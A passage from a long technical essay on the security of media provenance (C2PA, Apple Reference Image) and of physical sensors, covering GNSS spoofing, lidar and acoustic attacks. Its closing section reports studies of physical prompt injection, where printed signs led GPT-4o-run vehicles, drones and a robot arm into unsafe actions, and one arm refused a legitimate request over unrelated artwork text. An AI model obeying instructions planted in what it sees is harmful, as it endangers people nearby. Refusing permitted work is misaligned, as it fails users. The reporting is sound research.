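The Nikon and Pixel cases involve particular products, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* also examines whether the standard itself would be secure if products followed it. Researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency analyzed version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program.

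Their work includes the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers write down precisely which messages each party sends and what it checks, then use software, here the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, to search for the essentially different ways an exchange can unfold. The analysis assumes that an attacker can intercept, replace and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. If the search finds an exchange in which the camera and the validator end up with different values for something they should agree on, the protocol does not guarantee that agreement.

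The researchers combined this analysis with tests of real products to assess five goals. They attribute the first two to C2PA and argue that any provenance system also needs the other three.

| Security goal | Claimed by C2PA | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the credentials | Yes | Validators may accept revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity: validators detect changes to the parts of a file that the hash covers | Yes | Validators may accept revoked certificates |
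| Timestamp agreement: camera and validator agree on the timestamp | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp undetected |
| Validator consistency: validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree | No | Loose rules and missing information lead to contradictory results |
| Strong file integrity: validators detect a change to any part of the file | No | The hash may leave out parts of the file |

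All five failed. The revocation problem alone defeats every goal, because an attacker with a key already known to be compromised can sign whatever they like. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. In the only method it allows, the validator queries a server about a single certificate, which could reveal which file somebody is looking at, especially if each certificate belongs to a single picture, as on the Pixel 10. C2PA forbids downloadable lists of all revoked certificates, which the researchers say protect privacy much better.

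The formal analysis revealed that an attacker can remove an image's timestamp and attach another. The timestamp covers the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. The researchers replaced the timestamp on a test image, and validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original.

The last goal failed because of exclusion ranges, which are parts of a file that the hash does not cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the location data in such a range. When the researchers changed a photograph's location, a conforming validator displayed the false location without any warning. This weakens one of the better clues for detecting recapture, because an editor who compares a picture with its supposedly signed location may be looking at coordinates that anyone could have changed.

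The researchers also found credentials that stopped validating over time. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The verdict that C2PA fails every goal needs some qualification. The researchers consider the underlying cryptographic methods well tested and blame how the specification combines them. For the two goals C2PA claims, the failure they describe requires a compromised key. The coalition behind C2PA could reply that it never promised the other three, and that the specification allows exclusions so that people can remove private details such as a location.

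This defense is weaker on time and revocation. According to the C2PA specification, a signature with a trusted timestamp can be checked indefinitely to determine whether the signer's credentials were valid and unrevoked at the time of signing. A reader can hardly rely on that check if validators don't have to check revocation and an attacker can replace the timestamp.

The study also criticizes the conformance program, which it says certifies products largely on their makers' own reports, without examining how the products function or reading their source code. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes a process consistent with this, in which applicants submit diagrams and documentation and answer questions from staff. An assurance level is therefore mainly a judgment about a product's documented design. According to the study, the program also sets no security requirements for validators.

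Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Two of the changes listed for version 2.3 match complaints in the study, although C2PA does not credit the study for them. A manifest can now state which version of the specification it follows, and C2PA clarified how validators should handle responses to revocation queries. But version 2.3 also extended exclusion ranges to another hashing method, although the researchers wanted signatures to protect the whole file.

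They recommend mandatory revocation checks, timestamps bound securely to the content, and independent security audits of certified products. They suggest using additional signatures to handle the removal of private details. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until it makes such improvements.

### A true timestamp on a changed picture

An attacker who controls the signer can do much more harm with exclusion ranges. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) presented a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers from a draw on August 28. The file carried a valid timestamp from hours before the draw, but Buchanan had edited the numbers in after they were announced, and he made no effort to hide the editing.

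The timestamp came from a timestamp authority, an independent server that receives a hash and signs a statement that it saw that hash at a certain time. The server is supposed to act as a witness even if the camera's owner is dishonest, because the owner has no control over its clock. In this case the server worked correctly. But suppose a file consists of a covered part C and an excluded part E. The hash depends only on C, so

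a timestamp for time t shows that C existed by t,

and it shows nothing about E. In Buchanan's file, the picture was in E, so he could change it later without invalidating either the signature or the timestamp.

The demonstration depended on control over what the phone signed, which Buchanan had already shown in August, because an uncompromised camera would include the picture in its signature. It does not let just anyone alter the picture in an ordinary signed photograph. The timestamp should have limited what a dishonest signer could do, but it failed to. Buchanan is skeptical of the Pixel 10's built-in clock but has not tested it.

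Banning all exclusions would not work because some file formats need them. A PNG image contains checksums that must change when the signature is embedded. If the signature covered those checksums, each would depend on the other. A validator could easily reject a file whose signature covers nothing, but it is harder to tell whether a small excluded region is harmless or could change how the picture looks. Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify which parts of each format a signer may exclude and require validators to enforce the list. When he published, none of the verification tools he could find flagged his file as unusual.

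### What an update can repair

Validators are the easiest part to repair, because a new rule also applies to files signed years ago. If every validator checked revocation and enforced strict limits on exclusions, Horshack's pug and Buchanan's lottery ticket would both fail validation. Buchanan's forged photograph from August would be harder to reject, because its signature is the kind produced by a phone that hasn't been tampered with.

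A firmware update can fix a faulty feature like Nikon's, but some owners will not install it. PetaPixel hoped that Nikon could use its cloud service to disable signing on cameras with old firmware. On phones, attestation already reports how recently the phone was patched, and the certificate authority can require a recent patch. Phones are still vulnerable between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, and requiring patches does not fix flaws that governments and forensics companies keep secret. Buchanan thinks those groups in particular should not be able to forge signatures.

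Hardware already sold is the hardest part to repair. Buchanan says most of the hardware weaknesses cannot be patched, though software can sometimes shield them. His original attack stopped working on an inexpensive Samsung phone after a security update, but it still worked on Pixels in August 2026. If a phone cannot be shielded, the certificate authority can stop issuing certificates to that model, but honest owners would also lose the ability to sign. It could perhaps issue certificates at a lower assurance level instead, since the conformance program allows a device to rank below its product's maximum.

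Google says it is working with C2PA on higher assurance levels that would move protection deeper into the hardware, but new requirements cannot change the chips in existing phones. Gregory (2026) reports in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's latest iPhones sign photo data at the moment of capture. Before Apple released the feature, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage, and that the easiest attack might then be to photograph a screen.

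## Cameras that sign at the sensor

Buchanan could forge Pixel photographs because the phone's software handles a picture before the security chip signs it. A camera can avoid this by keeping a private key in the image sensor. The sensor signs the raw pixel values as soon as it measures them, so if compromised software later replaces those values, the signature no longer matches.

In September 2026, Apple brought this design to the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max with an opt-in mode called Apple Reference Image. Apple argues that signing at the end of the camera's processing is too late, because an attacker can inject false pixels on the way from the sensor or alter the picture through the operating system. Raw sensor values can't be viewed as a picture, so the phone makes a signed "digital negative" that Apple's servers can later develop into a JPEG.

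### Two keys and two signatures

Each sensor generates its own key pair on the production line. According to *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026), the keys are for ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature method, and Apple says the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple reads out the public key and certifies it. The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, has its own key. Apple also signs a device manifest recording which sensor and Secure Enclave belong together, so its servers can later confirm that both signatures came from the same phone.

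When the photographer selects the new mode, the sensor restarts through a secure boot, which lets only approved software load. In this mode even the sensor's own firmware cannot change the pixels. The phone then produces two signatures, which Husain and Nguyen summarize as follows:

σₛ = Sign(SKₛ, R ‖ h)

σₑ = Sign(SKₑ, H(σₛ) ‖ M)

In the first formula, R is the array of raw pixel values, and h is a hash of timestamp and manifest data. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. SKₛ is the sensor's private key, and σₛ is the signature made with it. In the second formula, SKₑ is the Secure Enclave's private key, σₑ is the signature made with it, H is a hash function, and M is metadata from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and digital zoom limits.

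Suppose somebody photographs the bridge in this mode. If software changes one pixel, R changes and σₛ fails verification. If software attaches the focal length from a different photograph, σₑ fails verification, because σₑ covers both the metadata and a hash of this photograph's sensor signature.

The second signature is weaker evidence than the first. The sensor measured the pixels itself, but Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that the zoom and exposure values come from software. A compromised phone could presumably pass the Secure Enclave a false value to sign. Apple says these values cannot alter the pixels, which limits the damage.

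In the access-control logic, "K controls p" is much easier to accept when K is the sensor's key, because p is the statement "my sensor read these pixels" and the key now belongs to the component that read them.

### An earliest and a latest time

Apple dates pictures using its timestamp service instead of the phone's own clock. The phone fetches a signed token from the service every 15 minutes on average worldwide and keeps the most recent one. The sensor's signature covers this token, so the picture cannot be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second timestamp, which sets the latest time the picture could have been taken.

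Apple describes both timestamps as signed with the sensor data, but the sensor cannot sign a token that does not exist yet. According to Gregory, the sensor signs the earlier limit with the pixels, and the phone adds the later limit shortly afterwards.

If the phone fetched a token at 2:00, took the picture at 2:09 and received the second timestamp at 2:10, a reader would know that the picture was taken between 2:00 and 2:10. A phone without a connection produces a wider window, because its last token is older and the second timestamp arrives later. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Apple Reference Image»* that if Apple's servers cannot verify the first token, they use March 31, 2026 as the earliest time. The feature did not exist before that date, so the window is still correct, but it may be months wide and of little use to an editor who needs to know whether a bridge collapsed this morning.

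### Developing the negative

The digital negative stays on the phone as a DNG file, a common format for raw photographs, until the owner decides to develop it. Raw data first need the processing that an ordinary camera does itself. One step is demosaicing, in which software estimates the two colors that each point on a typical sensor did not measure.

Husain and Nguyen write this as J = Develop(R; C), where J is the finished JPEG and C is the processing configuration, which the public can inspect. The sensor signed R, but readers look at J. A malicious version of Develop could turn a genuine R into a picture of something else, so readers have to trust the developing program as well as the sensor.

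Apple runs this program on Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that not even Apple can see the data they process. The phone encrypts the whole negative and uploads it. The servers then carry out these steps:

1. They verify both signatures and the time limits, and use the manifest to confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone.
2. They calculate a confidence score, which estimates whether the raw data really came from one of Apple's sensors.
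3. They develop the raw data into a JPEG and compute its hash.
4. They check whether Apple has revoked the photo or the sensor, and then obtain a final signature from Apple's signing service.

The final signature combines RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), Apple chose the combination to keep images verifiable for a long time, and ML-DSA-87 is meant to resist quantum computers.

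Every reference image carries the same Apple signature. When a picture desk checks a developed image, it is therefore checking Apple's statement that a genuine sensor signed some raw data and that this JPEG came from that data, not the sensor's own signature. This is the "A quoting B" case from the access-control logic, where Apple is A and the sensor is B. The desk has to trust Apple both as the maker of the sensor and as an accurate reporter of its output.

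Apple says outside experts can examine the software that develops the negative (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). It also records every production version of that software in a public append-only log, which makes it hard to swap in a different program unnoticed.

Husain and Nguyen point to some gaps in this arrangement. They cite research by Dittmar and colleagues, who found that outsiders could not build Apple's published source code into the exact programs that Apple ships. An expert may therefore read the source and still be unsure that the servers run it. Apple publishes the programs too, but sometimes up to 90 days late. In June 2026, Apple also announced that Private Cloud Compute would run on Google's cloud, with security hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Using several vendors may make it harder for one vendor alone to subvert the hardware, but users must also trust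 more companies and supply chains.

After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. A photographer who expects a dispute has good reason to keep it, because it is the only file that still contains what the sensor signed. However, a commenter on Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) quotes a warning from Apple that sharing an undeveloped photo may reveal the phone's serial number, and the full frame even if the photographer had zoomed in.

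### Confidence scores and revocation

The confidence score is a backup in case the cryptography fails, for instance because somebody has extracted a sensor's key and used it to sign fake data. A neural network checks whether the raw data have the physical characteristics Apple expects of its sensors. If a series of photos from one camera differs too much from those characteristics, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor.

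The score is probabilistic, whereas a signature either passes or fails. Apple keeps the network's workings private. Gregory considers this defensible because publishing them would help attackers, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the network is wrong.

Apple's revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo, so Apple can revoke a single photo or all photos from one sensor. Once one forgery is found, Apple can also trace others from the same phone, which Google cannot do with the Pixel 10. Phones and computers check images against a list stored on the device, so nobody learns which photo a person is looking at. This avoids the privacy problem that led C2PA to make revocation checks optional.

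Only Apple's private record links a photographer's pictures together. Schneier writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple's stated requirement is that an outside observer must not be able to tell. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple's privacy notice allows some photo IDs or device information to remain as business records after the owner turns the feature off. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also objected that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. A photographer in a war zone is better protected from the public than with a named credential, but still has to trust Apple to guard the record.

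Another commenter on Schneier's post worries that someone could compromise a journalist's phone to get Apple to revoke the journalist's evidence. That seems a fair concern after Nikon's revocation, which also affected honest photographers. Apple can revoke one photo at a time, but that helps only if Apple can tell the forged photos from the real ones.

### Other places for the key

Vronicle, a 2021 research system for video, separated capture from trusted processing before Apple did. It let viewers verify which camera recorded a video and exactly which filters were applied afterwards. The filters ran in enclaves, sealed-off areas of an Intel processor that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. Each enclave performed one fixed function, which made it easier to check.

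Vronicle kept the capture key in the phone's protected hardware, not in the sensor. Viewers therefore had to trust the path from the sensor to the key, much as they do on a Pixel 10, and Intel's enclaves for the rest.

ETH Zurich's 2026 signing sensor puts the key on the chip that measures the light, as Apple does. Anyone who checks its signature has to trust the chip and whoever vouches for its public key, but not the device around it. The signature shows only where the raw data came from. That data must still be developed into an image, and anyone checking the image needs a reason to trust that step too. Vronicle and Apple both rely on attestation to provide one.

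### Two programs, one photograph

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves, as Haldar and colleagues argued in 2004. Husain and Nguyen tested whether a program could pass every check in Apple's design, return the right photograph and still secretly keep information about it.

They built a model of Apple's system on an ordinary computer, with a client and two small servers, because researchers cannot run their own programs on the production system. Each server received a JPEG, resized and re-encoded it, and returned the result. The client accepted a picture only if the server's attestation was valid and the server's program appeared in a signed log of approved programs.

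The first program did nothing else, while the second also ran one step of machine-learning training on each photograph and stored part of the result. Husain and Nguyen added both programs to the log and sent 27 photographs to each. Both programs passed every check and returned byte-for-byte identical JPEGs. The checks were working, because the client rejected the second program when the researchers removed it from the log.

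The second program stored part of a gradient, which is the list of adjustments that training would make to a neural network's numbers. In the first layer of their network, each unit multiplies the input picture x by a set of weights W and adds a number b, called the bias. For a single picture, the gradient for the weights is the gradient for the bias multiplied by x. Writing ∇ for a gradient, it follows that

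x = ∇W / ∇b, provided that ∇b is not zero.

Anyone who has both gradients can therefore recover the picture by division. For all 27 photographs, the result matched the 64-by-64-pixel version the network had received to within 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel, which is rounding error. The stored data took up about 48 kilobytes per photograph, the space needed for three color values at each of 4,096 pixels, at four bytes per value. The program had therefore in effect kept a small copy of the picture in another form.

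The secret work was hard to notice from outside. In five runs, the second program's median response was between 0 and 2.1 milliseconds slower. In a separate test with files from about 1 to 94 megabytes, the extra work took between 3 and 57 milliseconds. A client with very precise timing might detect the difference, but the checks did not include timing. Keeping enough data to rebuild a photograph at full resolution would be much harder to hide, because it took about 1.5 gigabytes for the largest file.

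As Husain and Nguyen acknowledge, the experiment does not show that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's photographs. They chose a network whose gradient is easy to reverse, and they approved the dishonest program themselves. In the real system, Apple would have to approve and publish such a program, and an outside expert might find the hidden code. The experiment does show that a valid attestation, a log entry and a correct picture together do not rule out secret copying. Apple's promise that nobody can see the pixels therefore depends partly on inspection of its software and on Apple's good faith.

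This is a privacy failure, and the 27 pictures themselves were all correct. But the same checks would accept an approved program that altered pictures. Alteration should be easier to catch, because it leaves evidence in the output. If a photographer kept the negative, and anyone could run the same developing program and get exactly the same JPEG, a changed picture would stand out.

Husain and Nguyen suggest such an open, repeatable program as one alternative to Apple's arrangement, although they expect the corrections for particular hardware and the confidence score to be hard to standardize. Several independent parties could also develop the same negative and compare results, but then more parties would handle the photograph. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing anything about the raw pixels, that the program followed an approved procedure.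 These proofs still require a lot of computation for image processing.

### What the sensor's signature prevents

The design protects well against injection between the sensor and the phone's software. The bytes that reach the cloud must match a signature made inside the sensor, so controlling the operating system is no longer enough to pass off an AI-generated image as a photo. An attacker couldn't use a feature like Nikon's multiple exposure to pass off a false picture either, because the sensor did not sign the blended image.

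An attacker would now have to go after the sensor chip, its key, Apple's factory records or the signing service. These are much harder targets than the Pixel's software, but they are also more concentrated. Because all reference images carry the same signature, a breach of Apple's signing service could cast doubt on every one of them, not just the pictures from one phone. Apple claims that the design withstands tampering with the sensor, but it also built revocation in case it doesn't.

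Like C2PA, the design does not address cropped copies, screenshots or misleading captions. It also does not address anything that happens in front of the lens.

### Apple and photographs of screens

Apple promises that a reference image is a genuine photograph, taken within a known period by "a real sensor in an iPhone camera". A photograph of a television showing a fake bridge collapse meets every part of this description. It also meets Apple's requirement of "semantic authenticity", because the image faithfully shows what the sensor captured.

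Yet Apple introduces the feature by discussing photographs meant to prove that something happened. That is the stronger statement e, about the event, while the guarantee covers only p, about the pixels. Rechsteiner distinguishes the two more clearly, writing that a reference image establishes where a picture came from, not whether its subject was real. According to InfoQ, developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected soon after Apple published the design that someone could photograph a screen.

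Apple has not said whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. Gregory notes that its technical paper leaves this open, although other secure camera apps have checked for them for some time. The confidence score, as Apple describes it, would probably not help, because it tests whether the data came from a genuine sensor, which is still true when the camera photographs a screen. Apple could train a recapture detector on the raw data, which might preserve moiré and other fine traces better than a compressed JPEG, but it would face the same problem as earlier detectors, which failed on unfamiliar screens.

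The negative also lacks two clues that help with other cameras. Apple lists its essential contents as pixels, sensor metadata and time limits, without the depth measurements that Sony's cameras record. Gregory notes that the system does not use location for verification, because location data can be inaccurate and endanger the photographer. An editor who received a reference image of the collapsed bridge would have no signed coordinates to compare with the river's location.

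## False signals to the sensors of robots and vehicles

Signed coordinates would help that editor only if the phone had its position right. Phones calculate their position from satellite radio signals, which somebody nearby can imitate or repeat late. Cars, drones, aircraft and robots rely on many sensors with a similar weakness, and their software often acts on a reading before a person sees it.

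### From a physical quantity to a number

A sensor usually measures one quantity by measuring another. A phone's accelerometer, for example, contains a tiny weight on springs. When the phone speeds up, the weight lags behind, and a circuit turns its displacement into a voltage.

*SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes the chain of parts that most sensors share. A transducer turns the physical signal into an electrical one, an amplifier strengthens it, and a filter removes unwanted frequencies. An analog-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and outputs numbers. Each part processes its input as if it were valid, which *SoK* calls a "chain of blind trust". Someone who can change the light, sound or radio waves around the sensor can therefore change the numbers without access to the computer, which still receives a well-formed reading through the proper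 channel.

Putting a signing key inside the sensor, as Apple did, does not close this gap, because the sensor can sign a reading only after converting the physical quantity to an electrical one. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) says this conversion "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". *Sensor Security* (2022) proposes encrypting the physical signal before it reaches the transducer and calls this the ultimate solution. That could work if the defender controls the source of the signal, as with a satellite, but nobody can encrypt the light that a pedestrian reflects.

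### Intended and accidental signals

Yan and colleagues write each part of the chain as a function. Part i takes a signal xᵢ and some noise nᵢ, and passes on

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ).

Joining the parts gives the whole sensor, y = f(x₁, n), where x₁ is the physical signal at the transducer, n is the noise at every stage, and y is the final reading. An attacker adds a disturbance a′ at one or more stages:

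y = f(x₁, n + a′).

Engineers already design for n, but usually assume it is random. The attacker chooses a′ so that y is close to a particular false value, and the later stages process a′ along with the real signal.

Some disturbances are signals of the kind the sensor is meant to read, such as laser light shone into a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Others get in through ways the designers did not intend. A wire inside a headset can act as an antenna and turn radio waves into a false voice signal. Sound can shake an accelerometer's weight much faster than any movement it is meant to measure. A filter should remove such fast vibrations, but real filters let some through. The converter that digitizes the signal can then record a fast vibration as a slow movement, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film.

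Manufacturers can do more about the accidental routes, because shielding a headset's wire doesn't impair the headset, whereas a lidar that blocked laser light would be useless. Progress has still been uneven. A later *SoK* by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describes the understanding of weaknesses in sensor hardware as fragmented.

The 2020 model leaves out attacks that change the thing being measured. If somebody points a hairdryer at a thermometer, the reading is correct for the air around the sensor and wrong for the room. Recapture is a similar case, since the camera correctly measures the light from the television. For sensors in general, the camera's statement p therefore needs to be split in two:

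- p: the sensor produced this reading.
- q: the quantity at the sensor really had this value.
- e: the reading describes the wider situation that the user cares about.

With the hairdryer, p and q are true and e is false. With the shaken accelerometer, q is already false, because the device did not move that way. A signature made inside the sensor would be valid in both cases, since it supports only p.

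### How delay becomes distance

Satellite navigation is the closest parallel to recapture, because an attacker can deceive a receiver with genuine signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A delay of one microsecond therefore adds about 300 meters to the measured distance.

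The receiver's own clock is never exact, so the receiver has to solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates, which takes at least four satellites. If r is the receiver's position, sᵢ the position of satellite i, c the speed of light and β the clock error, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + cβ.

Now suppose that somebody picks up the signals with an antenna at another place, A, and rebroadcasts them to the receiver with a total extra delay d. The receiver then measures

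ρᵢ = |A − sᵢ| + c(β + d).

This equation has the same form as the one before, with A in place of r, so the receiver calculates that it is at A and attributes the delay to its own clock. A ship in the harbor mouth would appear to be at the other antenna. If the delays differ between satellites, the receiver can't attribute them entirely to its clock. When one satellite's signal arrives a microsecond later than the others, that satellite seems 300 meters farther away, which shifts the calculated position.

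Engineers call the rebroadcasting of genuine signals meaconing. Spoofing is the broader term for sending any false signal that a receiver accepts as real. Jamming only drowns out the real signals.

### Galileo's signed message

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets civilian receivers check that its navigation message is genuine. The message contains the satellites' orbits and clock corrections. The service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA, and it works as follows:

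1. A satellite broadcasts the message along with short tags, which Galileo has computed from the data and a key that is still secret.
2. The satellites release the key later, in the next 30-second block of the signal.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain whose starting point Galileo has signed. Anyone can check a released key against this chain, but nobody outside Galileo can work out the next one.
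4. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag and compares the two.

Receivers accept only tags that arrived before the key's release, so a forger cannot wait for the key and then use it to make a tag. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) requires receivers to check at least 40 bits of tag, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

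Galileo's authentication does not protect the signals' arrival time, which the receiver measures itself. The service definition lists data as authenticated but ranging, the measurement of distance, as not authenticated. In the access-control logic, Galileo's key controls statements about where the satellites are but not about when their signals reached the receiver, and the receiver needs both to calculate its position.

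*OSNMA*, by Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy of the satellite receiver maker Hexagon, reports on a prototype of the service, which they tested in a vehicle at a live jamming and spoofing trial in Norway in September 2023. Whenever the organizers broadcast an invented navigation message or invented authentication data, the receiver raised an alert. When the organizers rebroadcast genuine signals, the receiver reported the message as authentic but calculated a false position. The researchers stress that the authentication worked as designed, since the message did come from Galileo.

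ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers at earlier editions of the trial distinguished authentic messages from modified ones. This is consistent with Hexagon's results, but it does not cover unmodified messages.

### Recorded signals and the receiver's clock

Pirsiavash and colleagues estimate that a live rebroadcast must happen within a few milliseconds, because otherwise a receiver that was already keeping time could notice the jump in time. A recording played back much later should be easier to catch because the time in the signal would be old, but a receiver can notice this only if it already knows the correct time.

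According to Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, a receiver can rule out a replay of the whole signal with an outside time source accurate only to between 30 and 300 seconds. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) examines what happens if an attacker has tampered with the receiver's clock. Once the clock agrees with an old recording, the recording passes the check. A receiver that takes its time only from satellites therefore has no independent time to check the signal against.

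### Limits of the service

The EU declared OSNMA operational on July 24, 2025. In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the European GNSS Service Centre, which supports Galileo's users, reported growing use but acknowledged that the service does not prevent spoofing. OSNMA helps receivers recognize navigation data that Galileo did not authenticate.

Under the service definition, OSNMA's authentication does not guarantee the position that a receiver calculates, and the Galileo programme has no current plans to certify receivers. People may use the service only where a failure could not injure anyone, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems supplement it. A driverless car that steered by OSNMA alone would violate those terms.

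Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports OSNMA. Tachographs help authorities enforce limits on driving time. Like the owner of a signing camera, a driver or haulage company may want a false record. OSNMA's signed messages prevent the easier method, inventing satellite data, but rebroadcasting real signals could still make a genuine tachograph record the wrong place. It seems wise to combine OSNMA with other anti-spoofing techniques, as one EU-supported project did in a tachograph.

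Galileo is also preparing a Signal Authentication Service to protect the distance measurement by encrypting part of the radio signal that receivers use for timing. Anderson (2025), in *Authentication Security of PRF GNSS Ranging*, explains that a spoofer cannot predict such a signal before the satellite broadcasts it, which gives receivers a basis for trusting the distances. But an attacker can still rebroadcast the signal late without predicting it, so the receiver has to check for a delay. Anderson's analysis covers spoofers that estimate the secret code as it arrives and then replay it.

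Tests of the encrypted signal began in December 2025, with the goal of covering almost all the satellites during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. In July 2026, the center still described the service as a future addition. ESA says second-generation satellites will authenticate distances in all relevant frequency bands.

### Interference with aircraft and ships

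False satellite signals are already a routine problem for airlines. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) says that reported spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming by 67%, although part of the increase could reflect more diligent reporting. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids that problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. Aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 times in 2025 (provisional figure). These figures count lost signals, and IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in the same data.

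Pilots usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the satellite signals. Spoofing gives them a false position that looks normal, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* reports daily position errors of hundreds of kilometers for users, including civil aviation, in regions such as the Baltic and Black Seas.

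Airliners broadcast their positions to air traffic control and other aircraft, and IATA lists false broadcasts among the possible effects of interference. The controller then receives a false position from a genuine aircraft with a working transmitter. This is trusted-sensor laundering, even though the report carries no signature. IATA also warns that the terrain alert system may issue false "pull up" calls or fail to issue real ones.

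Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming has affected up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Interference also occurs far from war zones. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe a January incident involving seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reports that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands on November 9.

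### False echoes and false movements

A lidar also turns time into distance, but it halves the result because its light travels to the object and back, so one microsecond corresponds to about 150 meters. If light from another source reaches the detector while the lidar is waiting for a reflection, the lidar may record an object that does not exist.

Yan and colleagues summarize experiments by two teams, Petit and colleagues and Shin and colleagues. Both teams directed light at lidars of the kind used on autonomous vehicles and produced false points in the output. Shin's team also overwhelmed a lidar with light so that it could not take usable measurements. These experiments tested only the lidars. For the false points to make a car brake, its software would also have to group them into an object.

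Sound can make motion sensors give false readings, which can let an attacker control a machine that relies on them. In a 2017 study that Yan and colleagues also describe, Trippel and colleagues steered a toy car with a phone, whose tilt the car followed. When they played sound at the phone while it lay still, its accelerometer reported movements that had not happened, and the car drove accordingly. Two years earlier, Son and colleagues had used sound to disrupt drones by vibrating the part of the gyroscope that senses rotation. This made the readings unusable and prevented stable flight, but did not steer the drone.

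### Signs that robots obey

A newer problem affects robots that use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to decide what to do next. The model may treat words in the scene as an instruction, which is a physical form of indirect prompt injection. The camera correctly captures a real sign, so p and q are both true, and the mistake is giving the sign authority over the robot.

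In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with printed signs. They placed one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so the correct decision for the rear vehicle was to stop. They then photographed the scene from the rear vehicle's position under varying conditions, with and without a sign telling it to proceed. The table shows how often each model wrongly decided to move forward.

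| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, but concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to proceed. Burbano and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other one saying it was safe to land there, after which it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

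A false label can also change how a model classifies an object. When the researchers added police lettering to a civilian sports car in a simulated scene, a drone's tracking system identified it as the patrol car it was looking for.

These rates come from signs that the researchers optimized by computer, and some plainer signs failed. The models are also old, so newer ones may do better. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) is a more recent study of text notes left in a robot arm's workspace. It tests whether the attack depends on how precisely the user specifies the object, the destination and the rules.

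Making robots ignore writing as a defense would also make them miss writing that matters. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs, which autonomous vehicles already struggle to follow. Requiring proof of who sent each instruction could work in a household with a few known members, but not on a public street.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two opposite failures of a robot arm run by GPT-4o. When asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, the unprotected robot ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The researchers' system heeded the warning and ignored the artwork, but two demonstrations are too few to show how reliable it is, particularly against a sign written to seem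 relevant to the task.

### Signal checks and plausibility limits

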